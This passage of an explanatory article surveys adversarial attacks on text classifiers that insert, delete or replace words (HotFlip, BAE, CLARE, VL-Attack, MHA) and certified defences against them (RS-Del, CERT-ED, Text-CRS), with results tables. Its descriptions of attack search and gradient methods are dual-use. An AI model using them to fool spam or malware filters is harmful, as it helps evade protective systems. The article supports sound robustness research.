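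People could not do the same. For each task, the researchers took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly and gave the original and shortened versions to separate groups of crowd workers.

| Task | Human score on originals | Human score on shortened texts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about passages | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about images | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| Inference: entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 |
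| Inference: contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Inference: neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the passage questions, where they measure how much the answers overlapped with the correct ones. The fall for entailment is especially surprising because, in natural logic, deleting a modifier from a hypothesis should preserve an entailment. But that rule applies to sentences that remain complete, and input reduction often leaves only a fragment. Scores for neutral pairs hardly changed, perhaps because "neutral" is a natural answer when a fragment gives the reader little information.

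The workers also compared the shortened texts with texts cut to the same length by removing words at random. They preferred each kind almost equally often, so the words the model had kept looked little better than a random selection.

The question about the Broncos shows that deleting one word can be enough to change the right answer. The passage describes where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl. The model ranked "Broncos" as the least important word in the question, so input reduction removed it first. Without it, a reader could no longer tell which team the question was about, but the model still answered "Stanford University" with about 90% confidence. It gave the same answer even after further deletions left only "Where did practice Super?"

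Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Training rewarded the models for confident answers to complete questions but never taught them to be unsure about incomplete ones. The researchers therefore trained the models further to be less certain about shortened texts. Afterwards, questions about passages could be cut only to an average of 5.0 words without changing the prediction, compared with 2.3 before, and accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. These models predate BERT, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

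The Broncos example shows that a word isn't safe to delete just because it ranks low. The ranking measures how much the model uses each word, and its prediction may depend little on a word that every reader needs. If an attacker deletes that word and a later edit changes the prediction, the attack program will count a success even though readers can no longer recover the original answer from the text.

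## Why is substitution easier to search, filter and defend against?

Substitution also has technical advantages that have little to do with meaning. It leaves every other word in its place and pairs each new word with an old one. Many methods for finding, checking and defending against edits rely on one of these properties, so they need reworking to handle edits that change the text's length.

### Few deletions, many insertions

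An attacker who can only submit texts to the victim model has to test candidate edits one by one, so the number of candidates matters. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, the vocabulary has 30,000, and a thesaurus offers 50 near-synonyms for every word, which is the most that TextFooler considers. A new word can go into any of 21 gaps, counting the two ends of the sentence.

| Edit | Candidates with one edit | Candidates with two edits |
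|---|---|---|
| Delete a word | 20 | 190 |
| Replace a word with a listed near-synonym | 1,000 | 475,000 |
| Replace a word with any other word | about 600,000 | about 171 billion |
| Insert any word | 630,000 | about 208 billion |

At 100 model queries a second, an attack can test all 1,000 synonym replacements in ten seconds. Testing every insertion would take 1 hour 45 minutes, and testing every pair of insertions about 66 years.

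Deletion, by contrast, gives the attacker too few options. The 20 sentences made by deleting one word are quick to test, but if none of them fools the model, the attacker can only remove more words. There are about a million ways to delete any number of words, and most leave a fragment. Replacing any number of the 20 words with synonyms from a list allows about 10³⁴ combinations, all complete sentences that are supposed to mean roughly the same as the original.

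The table also shows that insertion offers hardly more candidates than unrestricted substitution. Substitution is easier to search because the synonym list cuts its candidates by a factor of 600. Attackers can also shorten the list for insertion, for example by using a masked language model to predict which words fit a gap. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler method from the TextAttack library, which inserts synonyms of words already in the text. In the 20-word sentence, that would leave up to 21,000 candidates, still 21 times as many as for synonym replacement.

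Importance ranking can further reduce the number of queries substitution needs. After 20 queries to rank the words, an attack can try the 50 synonyms of the top word first and may never need to replace the other words. The ranking doesn't apply directly to insertion, because it works by removing words and a gap contains none. An attacker could rank the gaps by the importance of the words beside them, but the best place for a new word isn't necessarily next to an important one.

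### Gradients need a word to start from

An attacker who can see inside the victim model can estimate the effect of a replacement without testing it. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, based an attack on this idea. A model converts each word or character into a vector before processing it. The model's loss, J, measures how wrong its output is, so the attacker wants to increase it. The gradient at position i, written gᵢ, shows how quickly the loss would rise if each number in the vector at that position grew slightly. Replacing word a with word b changes the vector from v(a) to v(b), so the loss changes by approximately

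ΔJ ≈ (v(b) − v(a)) · gᵢ

Suppose the old word has the vector (0.1, 0.5), the new word has (0.4, 0.2), and the gradient is (2, −1). The new vector minus the old one is (0.3, −0.3), so the estimated rise in the loss is 2 × 0.3 + (−1) × (−0.3) = 0.9.

Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives the gradient at every position. Simple multiplication then gives a score for each of the 600,000 single-word replacements in the 20-word sentence. The scores are approximate because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a word is a much larger change. To combine several edits, HotFlip keeps the most promising partly edited texts at each step and recalculates their gradients before choosing the next edit.

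The formula needs an old vector, a new vector and a gradient at the position they share. Insertion starts from an empty gap, which has no old vector and no gradient. Deletion has no new vector, and using a vector of zeros would leave a blank in the sentence rather than shorten it.

HotFlip avoids this problem for characters by treating an insertion or deletion as a chain of replacements, called flips. It gives each word a fixed number of slots and fills the unused ones with a blank symbol. Turning "past" into "pas!t" takes two flips: "t" becomes "!", and the blank after it becomes "t". Turning "ships" into "hips" takes five, because every remaining letter moves one slot to the left and the last slot becomes blank. HotFlip adds up the estimated effects of the flips and divides the total by √(2N), where N is the number of flips, because a longer chain makes a larger change to the input.

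These chains take longer to compute, so Ebrahimi and colleagues left out insertion and deletion when they trained a classifier on the attack's output to make it more robust. When they attacked a news-topic classifier with all three edits available, about 80% of the edits were replacements, and deletions were twice as common as insertions. The attack selects edits by their estimated effect on the loss, so preserving meaning can't explain this preference. Dividing by √(2N) may explain part of it, because this lowers the scores of long chains.

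The chains of flips stay short because each word has its own slots, so adding a letter to one word doesn't move the letters of the next. The words of a sentence share one sequence, so adding "Honestly" to the start of a 20-word sentence would take 21 flips, since every word would move along by one. The HotFlip paper describes only word replacements in its word-level attack.

### Filters that compare two words

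After finding an edit that raises the loss, an attack has to check that the edit is acceptable. HotFlip's word-level version allows a replacement only if the vectors of the old and new words have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the words have the same part of speech. It also doesn't replace stop words or swap a word for another form of itself.

The similarity and part-of-speech checks compare a word with its replacement. An inserted word replaces nothing, and a deleted word has no replacement, so neither check applies. Comparing an inserted word with its neighbour wouldn't help, because a useful modifier usually means something different from the word it modifies. In "Virus spreads quickly across Europe", for instance, "quickly" is harmless but not a synonym of "spreads".

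Word-pair filters can be very strict. With its filters in place, HotFlip fooled a sentiment classifier with one or two replacements on only 41 film-review sentences, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. In one scathing sentence, the attack replaced "good" with "terrific". The sentence's negative label was still correct because the compliment applied only to the film's name.

Filters that check only the finished text can handle replacements, additions and deletions. For example, HotFlip's character-level version rejects replacing, adding or removing a letter if the result is a real word, as when "good" becomes "god". Sentence similarity scores also work on any pair of texts, even if their lengths differ.

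But whole-text scores are a weak check on insertion. Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity between original texts and successful adversarial versions on three datasets. The two insertion attacks scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on average, at least as high as TextFooler on every dataset. They also tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which classified 66% to 89% of the insertions as semantically similar to the originals, compared with 58% to 85% of TextFooler's substitutions.

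These results could mean that the insertions were harmless. But an insertion keeps every word of the original, which may raise a similarity score even if the new word changes the meaning, as "not" can. A word-pair filter at least checks the edited word itself, whereas a whole-text score combines that word's effect with the effect of the surrounding text.

### Certificates for a fixed list of synonyms

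Changes in length cause the same difficulty for defences. The strongest defences come with a certificate, a proof that no edit from a stated set can change a model's prediction. A certificate covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they use only edits from that set.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, certified models against synonym replacement. They gave each position in a text a fixed list containing the original word and up to eight close neighbours. The attacker could replace any number of words, but only with words from these lists.

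Fixing each word's list of allowed substitutes in advance keeps repeated replacements from drifting away from the original word's meaning. When Jia and colleagues linked each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, 19,122 words ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Even with short lists of substitute words, the median film review in the IMDB dataset had 10³¹ possible versions, far too many to test. The researchers instead used interval bound propagation, which calculates a range that must contain the model's output for every version.

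Suppose the permitted words at one position are "slow", "sluggish" and "unhurried", with the vectors (0.2, 0.7), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.6). The smallest box around them runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first number and from 0.6 to 0.9 in the second. If the model's next step is to double the first number and subtract the second, the result must lie between 2 × 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.7 and 2 × 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. The three words give −0.3, −0.3 and −0.4, so the range is wider than necessary but contains all three results.

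The method passes such ranges through every layer of the model. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case, no combination of permitted words can change the prediction. Wide ranges make this hard to prove, so Jia and colleagues also trained their models to keep the ranges narrow.

Their best model for film reviews was certifiably correct on 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews. Its accuracy under a strong search attack was 75.0%, so the certified figure was close to the model's true worst-case accuracy. The same attack reduced the accuracy of a normally trained model of the same type to 7.9%. However, robust training lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%.

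*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* leaves insertion and deletion to future work. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same technique, interval bound propagation, to character and synonym replacements, which also keep the length fixed. Even with a fixed length, the technique has trouble with large models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the technique gave no usable result for BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers.

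### Why a change of length breaks the scheme

Each box belongs to one position in the sentence. In "The service was never slow", the second box contains "service" and its permitted replacements. If an attacker adds "Honestly" to the start, the second word becomes "The", which is outside that box. Every later word moves into a box made for a different word, so the original proof no longer applies. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that a single inserted word is enough to void a substitution certificate. Such certificates also don't cover the hyphens and apostrophes that Formento and colleagues inserted into words. Shao and colleagues tested their inserted phrases on models with this kind of protection.

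Larger boxes don't solve the problem, because an inserted word could be anything and the boxes would have to cover the whole vocabulary. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, show that the method then fails even when the length stays fixed. If an attacker may replace any one word with any other, the box at every position must cover the whole vocabulary. Together, those boxes contain every possible sentence of that length, including ones with the opposite label. The proof therefore depends on the short synonym list.

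Insertions and deletions are easier to defend against when only a few edits are possible. A defender can certify a 20-word sentence against any single deletion by testing all 20 shortened versions. Some earlier methods also cover restricted edits, such as removing stop words or repeating a word. But testing every possibility soon becomes impractical when the attacker can insert any word or make many edits.

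### Certifying a model by deleting words at random

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) defends against substitution, insertion and deletion using only random deletion. The method makes many copies of a text and drops each token from each copy with a fixed probability. A classifier labels the shortened copies, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The confidence in a label is the probability that a randomly shortened copy receives it.

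Suppose the method drops each token with probability 0.9 and an attacker inserts three tokens. All three disappear from a copy with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and the copy is then a randomly shortened version of the original text. If the confidence in the right label was μ before the attack, it is therefore at least 0.729μ afterwards, even if every copy with an inserted token gets a different label. The right label keeps its majority if 0.729μ is above 0.5, so when μ is above about 0.69.

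The bounds in *RS-Del* give similar results for the other edits:

| Attacker's three edits | Lowest possible confidence afterwards | Confidence needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions | 0.729μ | 0.69 |
| Deletions | (μ − 0.271) / 0.729 | 0.64 |
| Substitutions | μ − 0.271 | 0.77 |
| Any mixture | μ − 0.271 | 0.77 |

The reasoning is reversed when an attacker deletes three tokens. Random dropping would have removed the same tokens from 72.9% of the original's copies, and those copies are indistinguishable from copies of the attacked text. The remaining copies can have contributed at most 0.271 to the original confidence.

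For substitutions, we can pair each copy of the original with a copy of the edited text that has the same positions removed. In 72.9% of the pairs, all three edited positions are removed, so the two texts are identical. The label could change from right to wrong in all of the other 27.1%.

Under random deletion, certifying against substitution requires the highest confidence of the three edits, whereas under the synonym scheme it requires the lowest. Changes in length are therefore not inherently harder to certify against, but they cause problems for methods that tie each word to a position. Random deletion avoids these problems because deleting words from the original and edited texts can produce identical copies, even when the two texts have different lengths.

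The guarantee is not quite absolute, because the method has to estimate the confidence from a sample of copies. The method also limits how many edits a certificate can cover. With a dropping rate of 0.9, even a unanimous vote guarantees a majority only up to six edits of any kind, since 0.9⁷ is less than 0.5. A higher rate would cover more edits but leave the classifier with fewer words, and even at 0.9, 59% of the copies of a five-word sentence would be empty.

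The method works better on long inputs, and Huang and colleagues first tested it on computer programs, treating each byte as a token. They trained a malware detector on what was left after dropping 99.5% of the bytes. For 91% of the test files, the detector's answer was correct and certified against any 128 edits. Its accuracy on unedited files was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary detector.

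### From malware to ordinary text

CERT-ED extends the method to tasks with more than two classes and applies it to text, treating each word as a token. Huang and colleagues tested it on five datasets, with the language model RoBERTa as the classifier. The certified radius is the number of word edits, of any kind, that the certificate covers.

| Dataset and task | Average length in words | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it | Median certified radius |
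|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic) | 38 | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 231 | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

In one example, the attack CLARE fooled an undefended spam filter by inserting two words into a message. CERT-ED certified its prediction for the same message against three edits, so those two insertions could not have changed it.

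A defence may resist more edits than its certificate guarantees. Against actual attacks, CERT-ED did better than RanMASK, a defence certified only for substitutions, in 38 of 50 tests. Its advantage was less consistent against attacks that can change a text's length, even though CERT-ED was designed to cover them.

A fixed dropping rate is also a compromise, because a rate that suits a long article may delete all of a short review. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with the length of the text. For example, if the minimum rate is 0.9 and the average length is 200 words, about 20 words of an average text remain. A 400-word text gets a rate of 0.95, which also leaves about 20 words.

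This makes the proof harder, because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the dropping rate. But across four text datasets, AdaptDel and a more finely tuned version increased the mean certified radius by over 50% on average and lost no more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with the earlier methods.

### Other ways to certify added and deleted text

Text-CRS keeps the length fixed by filling short texts with blank tokens and cutting off the ends of long ones. It treats an inserted word as two changes, one to the order of the words and one to the vectors near the end of the text, and adds random noise to both. For synonyms, Zhang and colleagues chose noise that favours words with similar meanings. An inserted word could be anything, so for insertions they added general noise to all the vectors.

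On texts that had fooled undefended models, the method gave correct and certified answers for an average of 88.0% of those from TextFooler, which substitutes words, but only 79.3% and 77.1% of those from two insertion attacks and 77.1% of those from a deletion attack. The average over five attacks, including one that reordered words, was 81.7%. The attacks differ in more than their type of edit, so the gap suggests but doesn't prove that changes of length are harder to defend against.

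These percentages are not comparable with those for CERT-ED because Text-CRS certifies robustness only to limited changes in vectors and word order. It can therefore certify the outcome of many known attacks without guaranteeing that inserting one arbitrary word will be harmless. Huang and colleagues argue in *CERT-ED* that, measured in edits, Text-CRS's certificates cover nothing for texts of more than two words.

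Abad Rocamora and colleagues use no random noise. They calculate the most that one character edit can change the gap between a model's scores for the top class and any other class. If the smallest gap is 2.4 and an edit can change it by at most 1, the prediction is safe from any two edits. To follow an edit through the model, they use a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors. It counts an added or removed vector by its length and a replaced vector by the distance between the old and new ones, so it still works when the number of vectors changes.

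This certificate is exact and needs only one run of the model, but it proves much less. On AG News, the model classified 38.80% of texts correctly with a certificate against one character edit, and 13.93% with a certificate against two. The method works only for convolutional networks, which are older and simpler than BERT.

### When the certified edits change the right answer

Any certificate based on edit distance can cover texts that should get different labels. Deleting one word turns "The service was not slow" into "The service was slow". A certificate for one edit guarantees that the model gives both the same label, although the first is praise and the second is a complaint. If the model is right about the original, it must be wrong about the shortened version.

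Unrestricted substitution has the same flaw. *RS-Del* gives the example "He likes cat", which is one replacement away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A model certified against any single replacement in that sentence must get at least one of these sentences wrong. According to the paper, earlier researchers dealt with this by certifying only against synonyms, a restriction that has no equivalent for deletion.

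Certified accuracy doesn't reveal such errors. It counts the test texts that a model labels correctly and for which its prediction provably stays the same after edits, even if an edit makes that prediction wrong. A model that ignores "not" could therefore have a larger certified radius than one that takes it into account.

Random deletion encourages this kind of insensitivity. With a dropping rate of 0.9, "not" survives in one copy in ten, so adding or removing it can change the confidence in a label by at most ten percentage points. The results for CERT-ED suggest that this matters more for sentiment analysis than for other tasks. IMDB reviews are about as long as SpamAssassin messages, and the dropping rate was the same, but the median certified radius was two words for IMDB and six for SpamAssassin. Accuracy also fell most on IMDB, which Huang and colleagues think may be due to the importance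 of single words such as "not".

The problem is less serious for spam messages and long film reviews, where two or three edits rarely change the right answer. A certificate that the model's prediction will stay the same under arbitrary edits may therefore be appropriate for these texts, but a few edits to a one-sentence review can change the right answer, so keeping the same prediction can be a mistake.

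In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of edit distance themselves, calling it a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

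## Can a language model choose safe words to add or delete?

A masked language model can suggest a word to add to a sentence because it predicts words from the context on both sides of a gap. A thesaurus needs an existing word to look up. Several attacks insert words that a masked language model predicts, and some also delete words. The predictions give these attacks plenty of natural-sounding candidates, but the attacks still need a way to reject the ones that change the right answer.

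### A blank beside an important word

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) starts with the same importance ranking as TextFooler. For each word in turn, the attack either replaces the word with a blank or adds a blank to its left or right. An inserted word is meant to change the context in which the victim model processes the important word.

BERT then predicts the 50 most likely words for the blank. BAE discards stop words and any candidate that lowers the sentence similarity score below 0.8. It chooses among the remaining candidates the same way TextFooler does.

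BAE checks part of speech only for replacements, because the check compares the new word with the old one. In sentiment tasks it also removes antonyms from the candidates, which again makes most sense for replacement. The stop-word filter happens to block the insertion of "not" and "no", because both are on the list it takes from NLTK, a language-processing toolkit. BAE could still insert "never" or "hardly", which are not on the list.

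The table shows the accuracy of a BERT classifier on four sets of reviews against each of BAE's four attack modes: replacing words, inserting them, doing either, or doing both at the same word.

| Reviews | No attack | Replace | Insert | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 96.0% | 36.0% | 20.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| Yelp | 95.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 46.0% | 31.0% | 22.0% | 16.0% |
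| MR (film reviews) | 85.3% | 44.1% | 32.1% | 20.3% | 19.2% |

Insertion did more damage than replacement on all four test sets. The first three contain only 100 short texts each, so the gap between 11.0% and 14.0% on Amazon amounts to three texts. The MR set is more reliable because it contains 1,067. Against two older types of classifier, insertion and replacement worked about equally well.

Insertion may succeed partly because insertions pass the similarity threshold more easily than replacements. On Amazon reviews, the average similarity score was 0.92 for insertion and 0.77 for replacement.

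The two edits also succeeded on different texts. On MR, the "either" mode fooled BERT on 24.3% of the test texts where replacement alone had failed, and on 12.9% where insertion alone had failed. For 5.7% of the texts, neither edit worked alone. These results support Shao and colleagues' argument that insertion can reveal weaknesses that replacement misses, provided that the original labels are still correct for the edited texts.

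One of BAE's examples shows a language model choosing safe words to add. The classifier correctly rated the original sentence, "This film offers many delights and surprises", as positive. The insertion mode produced "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and the rating changed to negative. "Lovely" and "pleasant" add praise, so the correct label is still positive and the new rating is wrong. "Platform" is a worse choice because the sentence now seems to describe a streaming service, but it is still a compliment. The replacement mode instead weakened the praise by changing "many delights" to "enough delights".

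BERT probably proposed "lovely" because words of praise often appear together. When an attack inserts a blank, BERT receives the whole original sentence, including the words that determine the label, so many of its suggestions will agree with those words. Replacing an important word hides the evidence BERT would need to make such suggestions. But BAE selects candidates that lower the victim model's confidence in the label, so it doesn't favour suggestions that agree with the original words.

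### Merging two words into one

BAE inserts words only beside important ones and never deletes any. CLARE, the attack that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, describe, can insert a word anywhere and can also shorten a text. It uses a small version of RoBERTa to fill its blanks and has three actions:

- Replace puts a blank in place of one word.
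- Insert adds a blank after a word.
- Merge puts one blank in place of two neighbouring words.

Merge shortens the text by one word. If the model fills the blank with one of the two original words, it effectively deletes the other, as when "New York" becomes "York".

All three actions use the same conditions. Write x for the original text, x̃ for the text with a blank, and x̃(z) for the text after word z has filled the blank. The word z is a candidate only if

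p(z | x̃) > k and sim(x, x̃(z)) > ℓ

Here p is the probability that the masked language model gives to z, sim is the sentence similarity score, and k and ℓ are thresholds that the attacker sets. The first condition favours words that suit the context, and the second rejects texts that differ too much from the original. CLARE measures similarity within a window of 15 words around the edit, so a large local change still lowers the score in a long text. It then picks the candidate that most reduces the victim model's confidence in the gold label.

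CLARE chooses the most damaging of the three actions at each position, then applies the chosen actions from most to least damaging until the prediction changes or it reaches a limit. It compares positions with their new words already filled in, whereas BAE has to choose a position before it knows which word will go there. CLARE allows only one action per position, to avoid merging "New York" into "Seattle" and then replacing "Seattle" with "Boston".

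Li and colleagues tested each action separately on 1,000 news texts from AG News:

| Permitted actions | Attack success rate | Words changed | Similarity | Added grammar errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace only | 66.7% | 7.7% | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Insert only | 68.1% | 7.2% | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Merge only | 47.2% | 6.2% | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| All three | 79.1% | 6.1% | 0.76 | 0.17 |

Insertion succeeded about as often as replacement but caused more than twice as many grammar errors. Combining replacement, insertion and Merge worked best and needed the fewest changes. The Merge result is weak evidence about pure deletion, because Merge can also introduce a new word. AG News is also an easy test of whether an edit is safe, since a one-word edit seldom changes the topic of a news story.

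Merge works only on noun phrases. Li and colleagues say this restriction produces more grammatical text. A noun phrase can often lose a word and remain grammatical. In a story about the resignation of the American government's "cybersecurity chief", for example, Merge could shorten the phrase to "chief". If Merge also worked on verb phrases, it could shorten "The service was slow" to "The service slow", which is not a sentence.

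The restriction also stops Merge from turning "never slow" into "slow", but it still lets Merge remove some negations. About 12% of CLARE's merges on AG News combined a noun with a determiner, the class of words that includes "the", "a" and "no". In a restaurant review, merging "no complaints" into "complaints" would turn praise into criticism. Other merges change the facts but not the topic. CLARE's candidates for "cybersecurity chief" included "scientist" and "secretary", which would give the official a different job.

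### Testing CLARE's insertions

In one of CLARE's natural language inference examples, the premise is that a woman eagerly snaps her fingers and says a word, "but nothing happened". The hypothesis is that she became frustrated when the spell didn't work. The gold label is neutral, because nothing in the premise shows whether she was frustrated. CLARE inserted "unexpected" to make the ending "but nothing unexpected happened", and the victim model's prediction changed to contradiction.

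The word "nothing" reverses the usual effect of adding a modifier, so the insertion weakens the premise. If nothing happened, then nothing unexpected happened, but the reverse doesn't follow. The original premise entails or contradicts everything that the weaker one does. It neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis, so the edited premise doesn't either. By strict logic, the label is still neutral and this is a valid adversarial example, although the meaning has changed.

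However, readers don't always follow strict logic. If the woman expected her spell to work and nothing unexpected happened, perhaps it did work. Then she could not have been frustrated by its failure, and "contradiction" would be a reasonable answer.

In another example, a positive restaurant review praises a flavourful soup that "doesn't just taste like hot water". CLARE inserted "bland" after "taste" and, later in the review, changed "comes out fast" to "comes out awfully fast". The victim model then rated the review negative. The customer still denies that the soup tastes bland, so the first insertion exposes a weakness in handling negation. "Awfully fast" could be praise or a mild complaint, but the overall review is still favourable.

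A third insertion is much harder to defend. The original text describes Yellow Rat Bastard, a clothing shop in New York, and has the gold label Company. CLARE added "Mall" to the name, and the victim model's prediction changed from Company to Building. A mall is a building, so the new prediction was a sensible response to the added word. The new name sounds natural, but that doesn't make the insertion safe if the added word supports a different label.

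The thresholds reject many bad edits, but they don't guarantee a safe one. Removing the condition on the masked language model's probability raised CLARE's success rate from 79.1% to 95.7%, but it also raised grammar errors from 0.17 to 0.71 per text and lowered the average similarity score from 0.76 to 0.61. Removing only the similarity condition had a smaller effect, raising the success rate to 82.4% and lowering the similarity score to 0.70.

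### A blank that the victim model ignores

HotFlip's gradient formula needs an old word and a new word in the same position, and insertion and deletion each lack one of the two. VL-Attack, which Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) present in *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks*, fills the empty place with a special blank token. Before the attack, while training the victim model for its task, they insert the blank at a random point in each training text and leave the label unchanged. The model learns to ignore the blank, so the blank can stand for the absence of a word.

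Write v(w) for the vector of word w, v(b) for the vector of the blank, and g for the gradient of the loss at the position in question. To insert a word, the attack first adds a blank and then chooses the word with the highest value of

(v(w) − v(b)) · g

This is HotFlip's estimate of the rise in the loss, with the blank as the word being replaced. The attack tries the blank in every gap and limits the candidates to words that a language model gives a high probability there. For convenience, Guo and colleagues use the victim BERT model itself as the language model.

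To choose a word to delete, the attack gives each word wᵢ an importance score,

αᵢ = (v(wᵢ) − v(b)) · gᵢ

and removes the word with the highest score. The reasoning is that a word very unlike the blank must matter to the prediction.

The sign in this formula looks wrong. Replacing wᵢ with the blank should change the loss by (v(b) − v(wᵢ)) · gᵢ, which equals −αᵢ. Removing the highest-scoring word should therefore lower the loss most, but an attacker wants to raise it. The sign may be a misprint, since the method worked better than deleting words at random.

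At each step, VL-Attack picks replacement, insertion or deletion at random. It skips any edit that brings the similarity score below 0.5 and stops if it has edited 30% of the tokens without success. On IMDB film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 90.4% to 3.5% while editing only 1.3% of the tokens, or about three words in a 231-word review. The word-level version of HotFlip, which mainly replaces words, cut accuracy to 8.2% and edited 2.7% of the tokens.

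Guo and colleagues tested the blank by comparing VL-Attack with two simpler versions. One used BERT's ordinary mask token for insertions, and the other deleted words at random.

| Version | Accuracy after the attack | Tokens edited | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Attack | 3.5% | 1.3% | 0.87 |
| Simpler insertion | 5.6% | 3.9% | 0.77 |
| Simpler deletion | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.80 |

The mask token normally marks a missing word, so adding it changes the context before the attack has chosen a word to insert. The trained blank avoids this. It also lets the attack quickly choose which word to delete. But the experiment compares careful insertion and deletion with careless versions. It doesn't show how well insertion or deletion would work without replacement, or how many of the successful edits were deletions.

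VL-Attack's main limitation is that the attacker has to change how the victim model is trained. Someone trying to get a message past a company's spam filter can't do that, and the filter won't have been trained with the blank. VL-Attack is therefore more useful to developers who want to test their own models. The modified training also complicates comparisons with other attacks. Guo and colleagues copied their results for TextFooler and BERT-Attack from an earlier paper, so those attacks were tested on a different victim model.

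Like CLARE, VL-Attack has no rule against changing negation. In one inference example, the premise says that Rome "ceased to be a republic, and became an empire". The hypothesis says that Rome never ceased to be a republic and did not become an empire, so the gold label is contradiction. VL-Attack changed "ceased" to "not come", and the model's prediction switched to entailment. The edited premise is ungrammatical and no longer clearly says that the republic ended. The gold label is still correct only because the words "became an empire" contradict the hypothesis.

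Guo and colleagues checked the labels indirectly by training BERT on the edited texts with their original labels. Accuracy on ordinary texts changed by between −0.4 and +0.8 percentage points across four datasets. They argue that accuracy would have fallen sharply if most of the labels had been wrong. This is reasonable, but a model can tolerate some mislabelled training texts, so the test could miss a substantial minority of invalid examples.

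### Searching by random steps

Two other attacks use Metropolis-Hastings sampling to explore possible edits. They take a random walk through versions of the text, proposing an edit at each step and spending more time on versions with a high score.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, call their attack MHA. Its score for a text x is

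π(x) = LM(x) × C(x)

where LM(x) is the probability that a language model gives to the text, and C(x) is the victim model's confidence in a chosen wrong label. The attack moves through the text word by word, proposing to replace, insert or delete. It accepts the change from x to x′ with probability

min{1, [π(x′) × g(x | x′)] / [π(x) × g(x′ | x)]}

where g(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x. If the attack is equally likely to propose the edit and its reversal, it always accepts an edit that raises the score, and accepts one that halves the score half the time. Accepting some bad edits helps it escape from dead ends, and it can later undo them.

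For film reviews, Zhang and colleagues forbid any operation on sentiment words such as "great" or negation words such as "not", which prevents the most obvious deletions that would change a review's label. With this ban, MHA fooled an older type of classifier on 98.7% of the reviews. Alzantot's attack, which only replaces words, had the same success rate but needed slightly more queries on average (1,428 compared with 1,372).

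A second version of MHA uses gradients to choose its candidates and drops insertion and deletion, because their gradients are hard to calculate. It succeeded on 99.9% of the reviews with an average of only 748 queries, so in this test using gradients helped more than being able to add and delete words.

The gradient version has no deletion step, but its substitutions can have the same effect as deletions. In one inference example, the premise describes three men on a beach with refuse carts in front of them. The hypothesis is "empty trash cans are sitting on a beach", and the victim model correctly answers contradiction. When the attack replaces "empty" with "the", the model's answer changes to entailment. This substitution mainly removes a modifier, and if refuse carts count as trash cans, entailment may well be the right answer for the new sentence.

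### Why one attack holds back its deletions

*Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023) uses the same sampling technique with a different score, which adds the victim model's loss of confidence in the gold label to a weighted measure of sentence similarity. Once that confidence has fallen to chance level (one half if there are two classes), lowering it further doesn't raise the score, so the search can improve the score only by bringing the text closer in meaning to the original. At the end, the attack picks the successful text with the fewest changes.

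At each step, the attack chooses substitution with probability 0.6, and insertion and removal with probability 0.2 each. It tends to pick the positions that an importance ranking would put first. A masked language model supplies words for insertion and substitution, and substitution can also use near-synonyms.

Even after choosing to remove a word, the attack proposes the deletion only with probability 1/k, where k is the number of top candidates it considers for the other two edits. With k = 50, for example, it would propose a deletion in only 0.2 × 1/50 = 0.4% of steps.

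The factor 1/k makes one particular deletion roughly as likely as one particular insertion. It is needed because each position allows many possible insertions but only one way to delete the existing word, a reason unrelated to meaning. Without it, the attack would keep proposing the same few shortened sentences, while any particular insertion would rarely come up.

Ni and colleagues also varied how often the attack chose substitution, splitting the remaining probability equally between insertion and removal. They tested each setting on AG News with an older type of classifier. An attack counted as successful only if it changed less than 25% of the words and the similarity score was above 0.5. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so lower values indicate more natural text.

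| Share of substitution | Attack success rate | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.1% | 0.74 | 231 |
| 20% | 78.1% | 0.75 | 201 |
| 40% | 94.1% | 0.78 | 179 |
| 60% | 93.1% | 0.82 | 133 |
| 80% | 91.1% | 0.84 | 112 |
| 100% | 87.0% | 0.83 | 110 |

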